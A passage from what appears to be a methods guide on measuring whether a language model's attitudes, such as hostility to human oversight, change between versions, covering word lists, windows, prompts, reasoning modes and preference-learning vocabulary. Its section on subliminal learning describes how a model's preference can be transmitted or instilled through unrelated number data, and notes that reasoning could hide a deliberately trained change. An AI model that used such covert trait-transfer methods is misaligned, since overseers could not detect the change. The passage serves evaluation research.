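In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) calculated the PMI-based bias score on the Pile, a large public collection of training text, using a ten-word window and replacing the two word lists with "she" and "he". They then tried other pairs and compared how the scores ranked the vocabulary. Most pairs' rankings agreed with the original to some degree, but those for "aunt" and "uncle" correlated negatively with most of the others, as did those for "mummy" and "daddy". Noise from small counts would push a correlation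 towards zero, not make it negative, so the negative correlations probably reflect how people use these words.

The choice of pair also determines which words can be scored. "She" and "he" both occur near 46% of the English vocabulary that Belem and colleagues kept, "woman" and "man" near 25%, and "aunt" and "uncle" near 4%. Even "he" is ambiguous, because it is also a Spanish verb form and the Pile contains some Spanish. These scores describe training text, and scores for the text that models generate could be more or less sensitive to the choice of pair.

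### Newer models

The evidence that word choice affects results is weaker for language models themselves. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) tested models of the BERT family, which fill in blanks in sentences, with 94 pairs of gendered words and then with only seven common pairs. Scores fell with the shorter list and a couple of results lost significance, but the effects were small with either list. The paper describes its method as "slightly sensitive" to the words. The seven pairs were a subset of the 94, so the two lists were more likely to give similar results than independently written lists would be.

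*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) measures how concepts such as better Spanish change the hiring decisions of recent models. A language model writes the phrasings that stand for each concept. For nine concepts, the researchers had the phrasings written three times from scratch and kept everything else the same. The standard deviation of the estimated effect across the three sets averaged 0.64 percentage points, which is small in absolute terms, but so are many of the effects. The effect of better Spanish stayed positive but varied from +2.6 points with one set to +1.4 with the second and +0.7 with the third. The experiment varied the text the models read rather than the words counted in their answers, so it is only indirect evidence that the choice of word list matters in current models.

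Language models can also help to write the lists. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) criticizes existing lists for often being short and including questionable words. Its method prompts a model for words several times, which yields a broader set than a single answer. The method uses frequency in a large corpus to judge which words are relevant, and people check the candidates. Every word must represent its group clearly and unambiguously, so "oversight" would not qualify.

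### The window

The researcher's window was a whole sentence. Bordia and Bowman tried windows of between five and fifteen words on each side and observed that small windows give more focused information about a word, while large ones capture the topic. If the window is a paragraph, "dangerous" will often occur near "oversight" simply because both words appear in discussions of AI safety. A three-word window will miss the link between "oversight" and "oppressive" in "Oversight, in the view of many researchers, is oppressive".

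Their own results show that the choice of window can reverse a conclusion. They trained a model on news articles with and without a penalty meant to reduce gender bias, and scored the generated text with two windows. With ten words on either side, the average absolute bias score fell from 0.51 without the penalty to 0.38 at a low setting. With their unlimited window, it rose from 0.43 to 0.85, and it was higher than the untreated model's score at all four settings they tried on this corpus. On Wikipedia text, the same low setting reduced the score with both windows.

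Their other measure, the slope relating bias in the generated text to bias in the training text, fell on the news articles with both windows. A researcher could have reported either that the penalty worked or that it failed by choosing a different combination of window and summary.

### Grouping rare expressions

*Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs* compares two sets of stories without fixing a list of suspicious words in advance. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the stories in Spanish, in pairs such as one about Ana, a blind person with a work meeting, and one about Ana, who wears glasses and has the same meeting. Most multi-word expressions are rare, which makes their PMI unstable, so the method merges expressions into larger groups before comparing the sets.

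1. Replace every word except function words, such as "the" and "that", with its lemma.
2. Put all short sequences with the same set of lemmas into one group, whatever their order. "Enfrentó varios obstáculos" ("faced several obstacles") joins "obstáculos que había enfrentado" ("obstacles that she had faced").
3. Add up the counts in each group and drop the rare groups. The minimum is 40 occurrences for single words and falls to 10 for groups with four content words.
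4. Calculate the PMI-based bias score of each group, comparing the stories about disabled people with the others, and discard scores between −0.5 and 0.5.

The cut-off of 0.5 is roughly the standard deviation of the scores when the corpus is split at random. The random split is a useful null test, but the cut-off is lenient. If the random scores follow a normal distribution, about a third of the groups with no real difference will pass. That may be acceptable here because experts then read the highest-scoring passages, but the cut-off would be too weak to support a claim that a model had changed.

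Grouping assumes that sequences with the same lemmas have similar meanings, which Sinclair's evidence gives reason to doubt. The paper acknowledges that one group mixes "determinación adecuada" ("adequate determination") with phrases in which "adecuado" and "determinación" are separate items. Another group contains both "hacer del mundo" (to make the world into something) and "mundo la hizo" ("world made her"), so the world is changed in one and causes the change in the other. In English, the same rule would merge "oversight reduces risk" with "risk of reduced oversight" if the software treats "reduced" as a form of "reduce". Both phrases favour oversight, but a researcher who saw only the lemmas could not tell whether risk or oversight had gone down.

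The method doesn't merge synonyms, so "oversight" and "supervision" would stay in separate groups. It also still needs a list of expressions to ignore, because some differences are to be expected, such as mentions of canes in stories about blind people. Experts have to decide which differences these are, and another panel might decide differently.

### Computing the score every defensible way

Since no list is clearly the right one, the researcher can write down every choice she is willing to defend, compute the score for every combination and report all the scores. Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis. She might have four definitions of the node ("oversight" in the right sense, "human oversight", a set of synonyms, and that set plus the verb "oversee"), three negative lists, three windows, and two ways of treating word forms. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 scores for the change from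 A to B. Antoniak and Mimno recommend a smaller version, comparing the researcher's list with alternatives that have different properties. They note that permutation tests that only reshuffle the words already on a list don't account for the words left off it.

*BiAxisBias* (2026) reports the range of each model's bias score over five equivalent wordings of the questions. The size of that range varies from 5 percentage points for one model to 14 for another. Readers can then see whether a gap between two models is larger than the differences that wording produces.

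The 72 scores all come from the same answers, so 60 increases out of 72 are not independent evidence. To test them together, the researcher can use the coin-toss permutation from the previous section and record the median of the 72 scores after each round of swaps. The median for the real labels should be larger than nearly all of the medians from the swaps. The test cannot detect a mistake common to all 72 combinations, such as counting every apology for "an oversight" as a sentence about supervision, so she still has to read samples of the sentences.

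To satisfy the third premise, she should choose the combinations before she sees any results, and nearly all of them should show a change in the same direction and above the smallest size that matters. She should explain any exceptions. If the score rises in every combination that has "risk" on the negative list and in none of the others, she has learned that B writes "risk" near "oversight" more often than A does, and she should report that instead of a general rise in negative language.

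## Dependence on prompts and model settings

The multiverse analysis varies the words that the researcher counts but not the prompts, and other prompts would have produced other answers. Two linguists who count the same words in a newspaper's archive get the same totals because the text already exists. A language model instead has a probability distribution over answers for every possible prompt. That distribution also depends on the prompt's language, on the system instructions (text that a company or developer places before the user's message) and, in many recent models, on whether the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Any score computed from version A's corpus therefore describes A under the conditions the researcher chose. The fourth premise is that B's score would also have risen under other reasonable conditions.

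Temperature can greatly change which words a model writes, even when the model stays the same. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, at some point in a sentence about oversight, version A might give "burdensome" a probability of 49% and "useful" 51%, while version B gives them 51% and 49%. At temperature 1, the two versions write "burdensome" almost equally often. At temperature 0, the software takes the most likely token, so B always writes "burdensome" at that point and A never does.

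### Stories in ten languages

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) collected about 650,000 short stories from 23 models to find out which stereotypes appear in free text, and in which languages.

1. A prompt gives the main character one attribute, such as being Muslim or retired, and one of 36 situations, such as playing chess or going to jail. The attributes are of 19 kinds and have 79 possible values, so each model wrote 79 × 36 = 2,844 stories in each of ten languages. Native speakers translated the prompts by hand.
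2. Three language models, two of which are also among the 23 that wrote the stories, read each story and record the character's remaining attributes. The majority decides, and the value is "unknown" if they disagree or the story gives no clear evidence.
3. For each pair of attribute kinds, such as religion and income, a table counts how often each value in the prompts occurs with each value in the stories. The table has to pass a significance test, corrected for the number of tables, and reach a minimum effect size.
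4. Within the remaining tables, a second test with a stricter correction picks out individual pairs of values. A pair must also be at least twice as frequent as expected, which is a PMI of at least 1 bit.

A panel of 247 people in Britain rated the resulting 1,580 different associations, and Le Jeune and colleagues called an association harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations, including Claude Opus 4.6, even though it scores 99.7% on BBQ, a widely used multiple-choice test of stereotyping. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters to financial professions.

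Roughly half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in at most two of the ten languages. Stories linked rural life to illiteracy almost only in languages associated with developing countries, whereas they linked administrative support jobs to women in all ten. (For this comparison, Le Jeune and colleagues dropped the rule about being twice as frequent, because the expected frequencies themselves change with the language. Hindi prompts, for instance, produce many more South Asian characters than English ones.)

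The figure of one half probably exaggerates the differences between languages. Each model wrote only 36 stories per attribute value in each language, so the tests must miss many real associations. If an association were equally strong in all ten languages and the test had a 20% chance of detecting it in each, about 64% of detected associations would appear in only one or two languages. Low statistical power can't explain all of the differences, because it would not consistently favour one language. English prompts produced more harmful associations about Latin Americans than the other languages did on average, and only one of the 23 models showed the opposite pattern.

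The results for Christian characters illustrate a risk of translating prompts. Le Jeune and colleagues found more harmful associations about Christians in all seven European languages than in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, although they had predicted fewer such associations about a religion in languages whose speakers mostly belong to it. Most of these associations concerned poor education, illiteracy or African origin, and had little to do with religion. In the English stories, 47.5% of Christian characters were immigrants and 27.6% were native-born citizens, and 46% came from South or Central America. Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that "Christian" brings to mind a different sort of person in each language. A translation of "oversight" could likewise suggest a hospital inspector in one language and a government censor in another, and more negative words would then appear near it in the second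 language.

*StereoTales* counts attributes of people, not words, which avoids several of the problems with word lists. A character who "never learned her letters" and one who "could not read the form" both count as illiterate. Each story counts once for a given pair of attributes, however often it repeats them. The prompt sets one of the two attributes, and each model writes the same number of stories for every value of that attribute, so a model can't raise a score by writing about one group more often.

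The counts depend on the models that read the stories. In a hand check of 30 stories in English and French, those models agreed with human readers on 86.5% of attributes, contradicted them on 4.8%, and answered "unknown" for the rest. Nobody checked the other eight languages this way. Unlike an ordinary request for a story, the prompt also asks for many details of the character's background, so everyday stories might contain fewer of these associations or different ones.

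### An instruction to avoid stereotypes

Le Jeune and colleagues also tested whether an extra sentence in the prompt changes the result. In one version, they asked the model not to "propagate or rely on stereotypes". The paper's main text describes another version as encouraging diverse and inclusive characters, but they actually asked for "fairness and objectivity", so the experiment doesn't show how a request for diversity would change the result. The table counts associations that at least two models produced.

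| Added instruction | All associations | Harmful associations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 393 | 94 |
| Focus on fairness and objectivity | 379 | 94 |
| Do not rely on stereotypes | 327 | 81 |

Forbidding stereotypes clearly reduced associations overall, by 17%. Harmful associations fell by 14%, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The instruction seems to have made the characters less predictable in general rather than reducing harmful associations in particular.

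One sentence of instructions removed about a sixth of the associations, even though the models stayed the same. A company can rewrite an assistant's system instructions when it releases a new version, so a researcher who compares versions using text from the finished product can't separate the effect of those instructions from the effect of training.

### Reasoning on and off

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Molly Apsel and Michael Jones ran the LLM Word Association Test 50 times for each of fifteen stereotypes, with and without reasoning. Scores on the test range from 0 (no stereotyping) to 1 (complete stereotyping).

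| Models | Difference between the two conditions | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Reasoning setting off or on | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | Two different models | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning setting off or on | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt to think step by step | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The changes for Gemini and Llama were not significant. The result for Claude is the most informative because only the setting changed. GPT-4.1 and o3 differ in their training as well as in reasoning, so either could explain the gap between them.

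The effect of reasoning also depended on the topic. It was largest for the stereotype linking race to guilt and almost absent for the one about skin tone, perhaps because "dark" and "light" have ordinary meanings that are already negative and positive. In a second experiment, Apsel and Jones replaced the social groups with neutral words that tend to appear near positive or negative words in ordinary text, such as "restore" and "cause". The models paired these with positive and negative words as expected, and reasoning made no significant difference. If reasoning weakened all learned associations, it should have weakened these too. The experiment used only eight such words, but the scores for Claude and the GPT pair rose slightly with reasoning.

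Did reasoning remove the social associations or only keep them out of the answers? For Claude, the design nearly settles the matter. Turning on the setting doesn't alter the model's weights, and turning it off brings the high score back. The association must still be in the model. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring in the values a model learned in training from the start, or that the model first arrives at a stereotyped answer and then suppresses it. They leave open which is right, and whether the models that scored low would also be less biased on other tasks. (Reasoning could equally hide a change that someone had deliberately trained into a model.)

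A low score with reasoning on still describes how the model behaves, and it may be the more relevant score for people who use Claude in that mode. But comparing versions in different modes can mislead. If version A answers directly by default and version B reasons by default, a test at default settings could show a fall of 0.4 that the researcher could have produced in A just by turning reasoning on. She should test both versions in both modes where the company allows it.

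### Fairness metrics that disagree

If a model's score did not depend on the prompts, different sets of prompts should rank models in a similar order. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?* with three published metrics, BOLD, HolisticBias and HONEST. Each metric uses prompts that mention different social groups and measures how much the hostility of a model's continuations varies between groups. Across ten older models, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, the metrics' scores correlated at only 0.3 for gender and 0.18 for religion. With only ten models, a single correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the metrics could agree fairly well or not at all.

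Some disagreement is reasonable, because the metrics don't cover the same people. BOLD measures gender bias with prompts about American actors and actresses, and HolisticBias includes transgender and non-binary people. But Zayed and colleagues also showed that paraphrasing BOLD's prompts changed the models' scores substantially. They then had three language models write paraphrases, tried many combinations, and kept those on which the metrics agreed best. This raised the correlations to 0.90 and 0.98. They present this search as a way to make assessments more reliable, but searching many combinations for agreement will find some by chance, especially with only ten models, so the result is better evidence that the choice of prompts can produce almost any degree of agreement.

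Two tests based on the same psychological instrument can also measure different things. In *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, Cohen and Kincaid (2026) adapted the Implicit Association Test by asking a model which of two paired labels a word belongs with, such as "Male + Career" or "Female + Family". Half of the trials use pairings that go against the stereotype, and the score is how much accuracy drops in those trials. For gender and careers, accuracy dropped by 8.6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 0.4 for GPT-5, a drop indistinguishable from zero. Every word in this version has a correct answer, so a model that follows the rule well will score near zero whatever it associates with men and women. Cohen and Kincaid rightly say that a score of zero does not prove neutrality. The LLM Word Association Test has no correct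 answers, so the model has to rely on its associations.

A prompt that looks like a test can change a model's scores. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six open models to continue descriptions of people, such as "There is a person with long hair", and recorded the pronouns. When the prompt mentioned gender or contained an explicit instruction, the models favoured "they" more and "he" less. When Gao and Kreiss put "Gender Bias Test:" in front of the prompts of a published benchmark, the scores of all four Flan-T5 models fell sharply, and one went from 0.42 to −0.10, which reverses the direction of the bias. Flan-T5 is old and small, and newer models may react differently. Gao and Kreiss point out that this effect can occur without a model knowing it is being tested, since text about gender bias may contain more neutral pronouns. Similarly, a model asked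 "Do you support human oversight of AI?" may use the language of policy statements, which it would not use in a story about a laboratory.

### When the direction of a shift depends on the prompts

Co-occurrence rates can vary with the prompt without harming a comparison between models A and B, because much of the effect cancels when both receive identical prompts. The comparison is unreliable when the *difference* between A and B changes sign from one prompt to another. The invented figures below are the shares of sentences about oversight that contain a negative word.

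| Prompts | A | B, harmless case | B, harmful case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy memos | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Short stories | 20% | 28% | 12% |
| Combined, with 80% of the sentences from memos | 12.0% | 17.6% | 14.4% |
| Combined, with 20% of the sentences from memos | 18.0% | 25.4% | 12.6% |

In the harmless case, B is more negative than A with either mix of prompts. In the harmful case, B looks more hostile to oversight than A if most of the sentences come from memos, and less hostile if most come from stories. A researcher who used only one kind of prompt would get a precise answer and have no reason to doubt it.

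Identical prompts don't remove every problem, as the column for A shows. Suppose that B has the same rates as A, 10% in memos and 20% in stories, but writes about oversight mostly in its stories, while A does so mostly in its memos. The combined rate then rises from 12% for A to 18% for B, although the two versions have the same rate for each kind of prompt. The same problem arose with "faced" and "facing", and the remedy is the same. The researcher compares the versions separately for memos and for stories, then averages the two changes using weights she fixed in advance.

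*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector that doesn't concern bias, gives mostly reassuring evidence about how often real comparisons resemble the harmful case. Changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by 14% of the gap between the best and worst models. Individual models moved by up to seven places in the ranking, but mainly in the middle, where the scores were nearly equal.

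Changing the wording of a prompt can reverse a comparison between two bias scores. In *BanglaBBQ*, Gomes, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked models about stereotypes common in Bangladesh, in English and Bangla, with three wordings of the instructions. Every model leaned towards the stereotype under every wording. But GPT-4.1-mini was less biased in Bangla than in English with the first wording and more biased in Bangla with the third. Such reversals matter for claims about value shifts, which depend on the difference between scores. Gomes and colleagues conclude that people should compare scores only under the same prompt. That advice is sound but incomplete, because a single shared prompt would have hidden the reversal.

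*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the language of the prompt changes the size of a bias but not its direction. However, its average scores for Chinese entities have opposite signs under English prompts (0.021) and Chinese prompts (−0.054).

*BiAxisBias* gives the most direct estimate for recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It presents the same 200 stereotypes in four task formats, such as completing a sentence or choosing between two options. Nine of the 28 pairs among its eight models changed order from one format to another. Rewording a question within one format had less effect, so a researcher who tests only paraphrases misses the larger source of variation. With three equivalent wordings, the rankings mostly held, and models changed their answer on 10.5% of the stereotypes on average. They also did so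 on 6.3% when they received an identical question three times at temperature 0.

### Choosing and combining conditions

The same benchmark compared ways of dividing 200 answers per model among prompt templates. When all 200 answers came from one template, a model's score differed from its score over all 360 templates by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and 20.6% of model pairs were ranked in the wrong order. Spreading the answers at random over all the templates reduced these errors to 1.9 points and 4.8%. Part of this improvement follows from the design, because the random sample comes from the same templates used to calculate the reference scores. The result still shows that a researcher who can collect only a limited number of answers should add templates before collecting more answers per template.

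*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) describes a simple way to find new kinds of prompt, which is to ask a model the same question directly and inside an unrelated scenario, 30 times each. When asked to choose a random popular butterfly, one model always answered "Monarch". The bias is deep if the model also picks the monarch for the front of a birthday invitation, and shallow if it no longer favours the monarch there. Applying this method to oversight would mean putting the same proposal for supervising an AI system into a memo, a story, an email between engineers and a school debate.

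To meet the fourth premise, the researcher first has to say which kinds of prompt, languages, system instructions, temperatures and reasoning modes her claim covers. She then runs both versions under all these conditions, calculates the change within each, and checks that it nearly always has the same sign. A few exceptions may be due to chance, so she also needs an interval for how much the change differs between conditions.

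The confidence interval for the difference between memos and stories will be wide. In the earlier calculation with clustered sentences, the standard error of the change was 0.287. If half of the same data came from memos and half from stories, the standard error would be about 0.41 for the change in each half and 0.57 for the difference between the two changes. The difference would be detectable only if the odds ratio changed by a factor about three times as large for one kind of prompt as for the other. Measuring this difference as precisely as the overall change would take four times as much text. A statistically insignificant difference between memos and stories is therefore weak evidence that the prompts don't matter.

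If B's score rises in memos and falls in stories, no way of averaging the scores will show that B is more hostile to oversight in general. The researcher can report the two results separately. If she has a log of real conversations, she can also weight the prompts by how often users send each kind, and claim only that B's users will see more negative sentences about oversight than A's users did.

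## Changes of wording and changes of attitude

The claim that B's users will see more negative words near "oversight" is about B's wording. The fifth premise is that the new wording expresses a changed attitude. Suppose negative words really do appear in 10% of version A's sentences about oversight and 15% of version B's, and that the increase holds for every reasonable word list and prompt. Whether B is more hostile to oversight still depends on what those sentences assert.

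Texts differ in what they mention, in their style, and in what they endorse or reject. Co-occurrence measures detect what a text mentions and, indirectly, its style. They can detect endorsement only if texts for and against something use different words. The sentences below are invented, and the negative list now includes "threat".

| Sentence | "Oversight" with a listed negative word? | Attitude to oversight |
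|---|---|---|
| "Oversight is oppressive." | Yes | Against |
| "Oversight is not a threat." | Yes | In favour |
| "Critics call oversight oppressive." | Yes | None expressed |
| "I can't help you avoid oversight, because that could be harmful." | Yes | In favour, if anything |
| "Oversight failed at the clinic, with dangerous results." | Yes | None expressed |
| "Oversight is a fine way to make sure nothing ever gets finished." | No | Against |

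A program would count five of these sentences, four of which express no hostility to oversight. It would miss the sarcastic one.

### Negative words without hostility

Ignoring negative words that follow "not" corrects some of the errors caused by negation. This rule handles "Oversight is not a threat", but it misses "hardly a threat" and wrongly discards "oppressive" in "not only oppressive but useless". Errors from negation matter most if the two versions negate at different rates. If B produces more sentences like "Oversight is not a threat but a safeguard", then without this rule its negative count will rise even though those sentences praise oversight.

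Reported opinions cause a similar problem. A version trained to give more balanced answers will mention critics more often, and so use more of the critics' words. Sometimes the model takes a side because it is instructed to. In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations*, Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write fifty comments on an invented news story about business regulation, half for more government involvement and half for less. Comments on both sides described monopolies as harmful and supported monitoring competition. Neither counting "harmful" across the comments nor reading them would show which side GPT-4 favours, since it was following instructions.

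Refusals can raise the rate quickly. If B declines 70 requests with the refusal in the table, its negative sentences go from 120 out of 1,200 (10%) to 190 out of 1,270 (15%). The number of refusals in a corpus depends on the prompts and on how the researcher cleans the text. In the corpora of Milička and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo almost never refused to continue an English text when it had short system instructions, but it refused 7% of the time when it had long ones imitating ChatGPT's. They removed refusals from their cleaned corpus but kept cases where a model wrote a "safer" story than the one requested. A researcher who studies attitudes should probably count refusals separately instead of removing them, because declining a request is a decision.

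B may also choose different topics from A under the same prompt. Asked for a story about a laboratory, A might describe a successful inspection and B an accident that the inspectors missed. Comparing the versions one prompt at a time doesn't remove this difference, because the model chose the topic. The researcher can report that B writes more about failures of oversight, which is a real change in behaviour and arguably a kind of attitude. But it doesn't show that B has a lower opinion of oversight, since people who want stricter inspections also write about failed ones.

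The researcher can separate these cases directly by reading the sentences without knowing which version wrote them. Suppose she sorts all the joint sentences and gets the following result, again invented, with percentages given as shares of all the sentences about oversight.

| What the sentence does | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Criticises oversight | 8 (2%) | 24 (2%) |
| Defends oversight or warns of its absence | 20 (5%) | 96 (8%) |
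| Reports someone else's criticism | 8 (2%) | 36 (3%) |
| Refuses a request | 4 (1%) | 24 (2%) |
| All joint sentences | 40 (10%) | 180 (15%) |

B's higher score comes entirely from sentences that don't criticise oversight. But both counts of critical sentences are small. Even if the sentences were independent, the interval for the ratio of the two critical rates would run from about 0.45 to 2.2, so a doubling remains possible. She also has to read a sample of the sentences without a listed word, because sarcasm and disagreement expressed in other words would appear there.

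### What preference learning does to vocabulary

To build an assistant, companies usually train a base model to predict text, then train it to follow instructions, and then train it to produce the kind of answer that human raters prefer (preference learning). The result, often called an instruct model, can have a recognisable house style. Milička and colleagues found "a testament to the" 163 times per million words in their English model corpora and not once in the matching human corpus. The phrase comes mainly from instruct models made by several companies. The researchers suggest that it spreads because companies train models on text from other models. A measure that counted "testament" as an admiring word would show a large rise in admiration for almost everything, even if only the wording had changed.

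Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, developed a method for finding such words without a predefined list. They used six pairs of small open models from the Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi families, each pair consisting of a base model and its instruct version.

1. Take 42,000 abstracts of biomedical papers from 2012 to 2021, before ChatGPT, and cut each in half.
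2. Have both models in a pair continue the first half. The human author's second half serves as the comparison.
3. Pick a window of 50 words at the same relative position in all three continuations, and record which lemmas occur in it. A lemma counts once however often it appears.
4. Calculate the share of windows that contain each lemma: H for the human text, B for the base model and I for the instruct model.

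The Lexical Alignment Score is the model's share minus the human share. The Triangulated Preference Shift is meant to isolate what happened after base training:

min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H).

If a lemma occurs in 10% of human windows, 12% of base windows and 20% of instruct windows, the result is min(10, 8) − 2, or 6 percentage points. If it occurred in 18% of base windows instead, the result would be min(10, 2) − 8, or −6 percentage points.

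Averaged over the six families, the largest shifts were in small grammatical words, with 13.0 points for "to" before a verb and 11.2 for "these". "Furthermore" gained 7.5, "highlight" 5.7 and "crucial" 5.2. Comparison with the base model is needed to identify the effect of later training. Instruct models overused "suggest" by 9.3 points compared with the human authors, but base models overused it by 9.6, so later training can't be the cause. The method also recovered most of the words that other researchers had picked out by hand, including 240 of the 291 on one list.

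Because the score is a difference between shares, it favours common words. A word that went from 0.1% of windows to 1% would gain at most 0.9 points, despite becoming ten times as common. Juzek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest ratios for such cases. The score's name also implies more than the comparison can show. Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026) note in a companion paper, *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, that the comparison can't separate the effects of preference learning from those of instruction training, since the instruct models have been through both.

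Juzek and colleagues say that they don't study value alignment directly, but their results are relevant to it. All six families showed the shift, so a new version with different preference training will probably have a different vocabulary even if its attitudes haven't changed. The log odds ratio corrects for this if the new style multiplies the odds of a word by the same factor on every subject, because the factor cancels. It doesn't correct for a style that appears only in formal answers if most sentences about oversight are in formal answers.

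Ming and colleagues also used Wiktionary to sort the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into those of Germanic origin and those of Romance origin (mostly French and Latin). With few exceptions, the instruct models used a larger share of Romance words, such as "enhance" and "nuanced", than their base models did. French words came into English through a ruling class and still sound formal, so they suggest that the models may have shifted towards a "language of prestige".

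In Llama, the Romance share rose among nouns and adverbs but fell overall, because those two classes made up less of the text. This is the same effect of a changing mix that "faced" and "facing" produced. Ming and colleagues call their classification an oversimplification and say that the prestige reading needs more evidence. A plainer explanation is that raters liked answers that sounded expert, and expert English is full of Latin. The preference would then be the raters' taste in prose, and the models could have learned it without acquiring any view about social rank. (Juzek and colleagues likewise point out that the training may have worked as intended, with models matching the preferences of the people who rated the answers rather than those of users.)

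The shift could easily affect a word list. "Harmful" has a Germanic root and "detrimental" has a Latin one. If B writes "detrimental" where A wrote "harmful", a list with only "harmful" will make B look friendlier to oversight than A, although both versions mean the same thing.

### A preference passed on through numbers

An attitude can also change while the counts stay the same. B might criticise oversight sarcastically, or in words that nobody thought to list. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described a more surprising case, subliminal learning, in which a model can acquire another model's preference by training on text that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

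1. System instructions tell a "teacher" model that it loves, say, cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers. Software discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and the researchers collect 10,000 valid answers.
3. A "student", which is a copy of the original model without those instructions, trains on the number lists.
4. The researchers ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each, and record how often the answer contains "cat".

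When wolves were the chosen animal, the original Qwen model named a wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training on the numbers under Qwen's default system instructions, the student named one in up to 50.4%.

The effect is fragile. These students trained with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system instructions. A student trained under instructions calling it ChatGPT named a wolf in 97.9% of its answers under those instructions and in 0.9% under Qwen's own instructions. However, Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models using OpenAI's training service, whose training method OpenAI doesn't disclose.

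A teacher model told to love cats can pass that preference to a student model trained on numbers the teacher generates. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly one direction, and that training on the numbers shifts the student's activity the same way. This works mainly when teacher and student start as the same model. The link between the numbers and the animal seems to be an accident of that model's weights. If it depended on meaning (nines for a cat's nine lives, for example), random noise in the weights should weaken it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that adding such noise to both teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama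 model. It also reports that Cloud and colleagues could not identify the preference from the numbers, even with language models as judges.

Training text can change a model's reported preference even if it doesn't come from a model with that preference. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers and changed the models' reported favourite animal by choosing which numbers to leave out of the training signal.

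The word "cat" never appears in the teacher's number lists, whether or not the teacher prefers cats, so an unchanged co-occurrence count in unrelated text is no evidence of an unchanged preference. Counts can still work in text where the subject comes up. Nief and colleagues detect the student's preference by looking for a single word in answers to a question about animals. The researcher should therefore look for changes of attitude in text about supervising AI systems, because counts from even a million sentences of recipes and computer code would not show that a version had turned completely against oversight.

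### Semantic prosody

Some corpus linguists have argued that the words that typically occur near a word can reveal attitude, even when the word itself looks neutral. "Cause" typically occurs with words like "problems", "damage" and "death", and "provide" with "information", "services" and "aid". John Sinclair noticed that "happen" and "set in" usually go with unpleasant events. He called this tendency semantic prosody and described it as a kind of attitudinal meaning beyond a word's dictionary definition. Bill Louw, who introduced the term in print in 1993, defined it as a "consistent aura of meaning" that a word takes on from the words it occurs with. For example, "bent on" suggests that somebody is determined to do something bad. Louw believed that prosody could reveal a writer's attitude. In his view, a writer who describes people as "bent on" something admirable is either being ironic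 or unintentionally revealing insincerity.

If Louw is right, a word that constantly appears among negative words will eventually become negative itself. A rise in the negative collocates of "oversight" would then be a sign that the word was becoming a term of disapproval in B's usage, which is close to what the fifth premise requires.

In a detailed 2005 critique of Louw, Whitsitt found the arguments for the concept unconvincing and complained that linguists were using at least three different definitions without discussing the differences. The word "alleviate" is also a simple counterexample to the idea that words take on the tone of the words around them. It nearly always appears next to "pain", "poverty" or "suffering", yet it is a word of approval, because alleviating these things is good. "Oversight" may well be the same kind of word. People write about it next to dangers because they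 expect it to prevent them.

Susan Hunston's 2007 reassessment makes a different objection, that the tone belongs to a longer phrase in a particular kind of text rather than to a single word, so it doesn't carry over to every use. "Cause" sounds ominous in a sentence about somebody's life, but in a physics paper it may just connect two events. Judging the tone is also a problem. Dilts and Newman (2006) observe in *A note on quantifying “good” and “bad” prosodies* that a prosody is usually "positive" or "negative" because the researcher understood the contexts that way. And a convention of English can't reveal much about one writer, since anyone who writes "cause damage" is using the verb as everybody else does.

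In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, the models tended to pair neutral words such as "restore" and "cause" with good or bad words, depending on which kind they usually appear with. But when asked to rate how positive or negative each word was, none of the four models rated the four words that usually appear with positive words significantly differently from the four that usually appear with negative ones. This suggests that a model can associate a word with bad things without judging the word itself bad.

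The ratings are weak evidence because, with four words per group, only a very large difference would be significant, and the observed differences all had the same sign. The choice of words is stronger evidence. "Ease" is in the negative group because it occurs with pain and tension, which it reduces.

### Dictionaries of values

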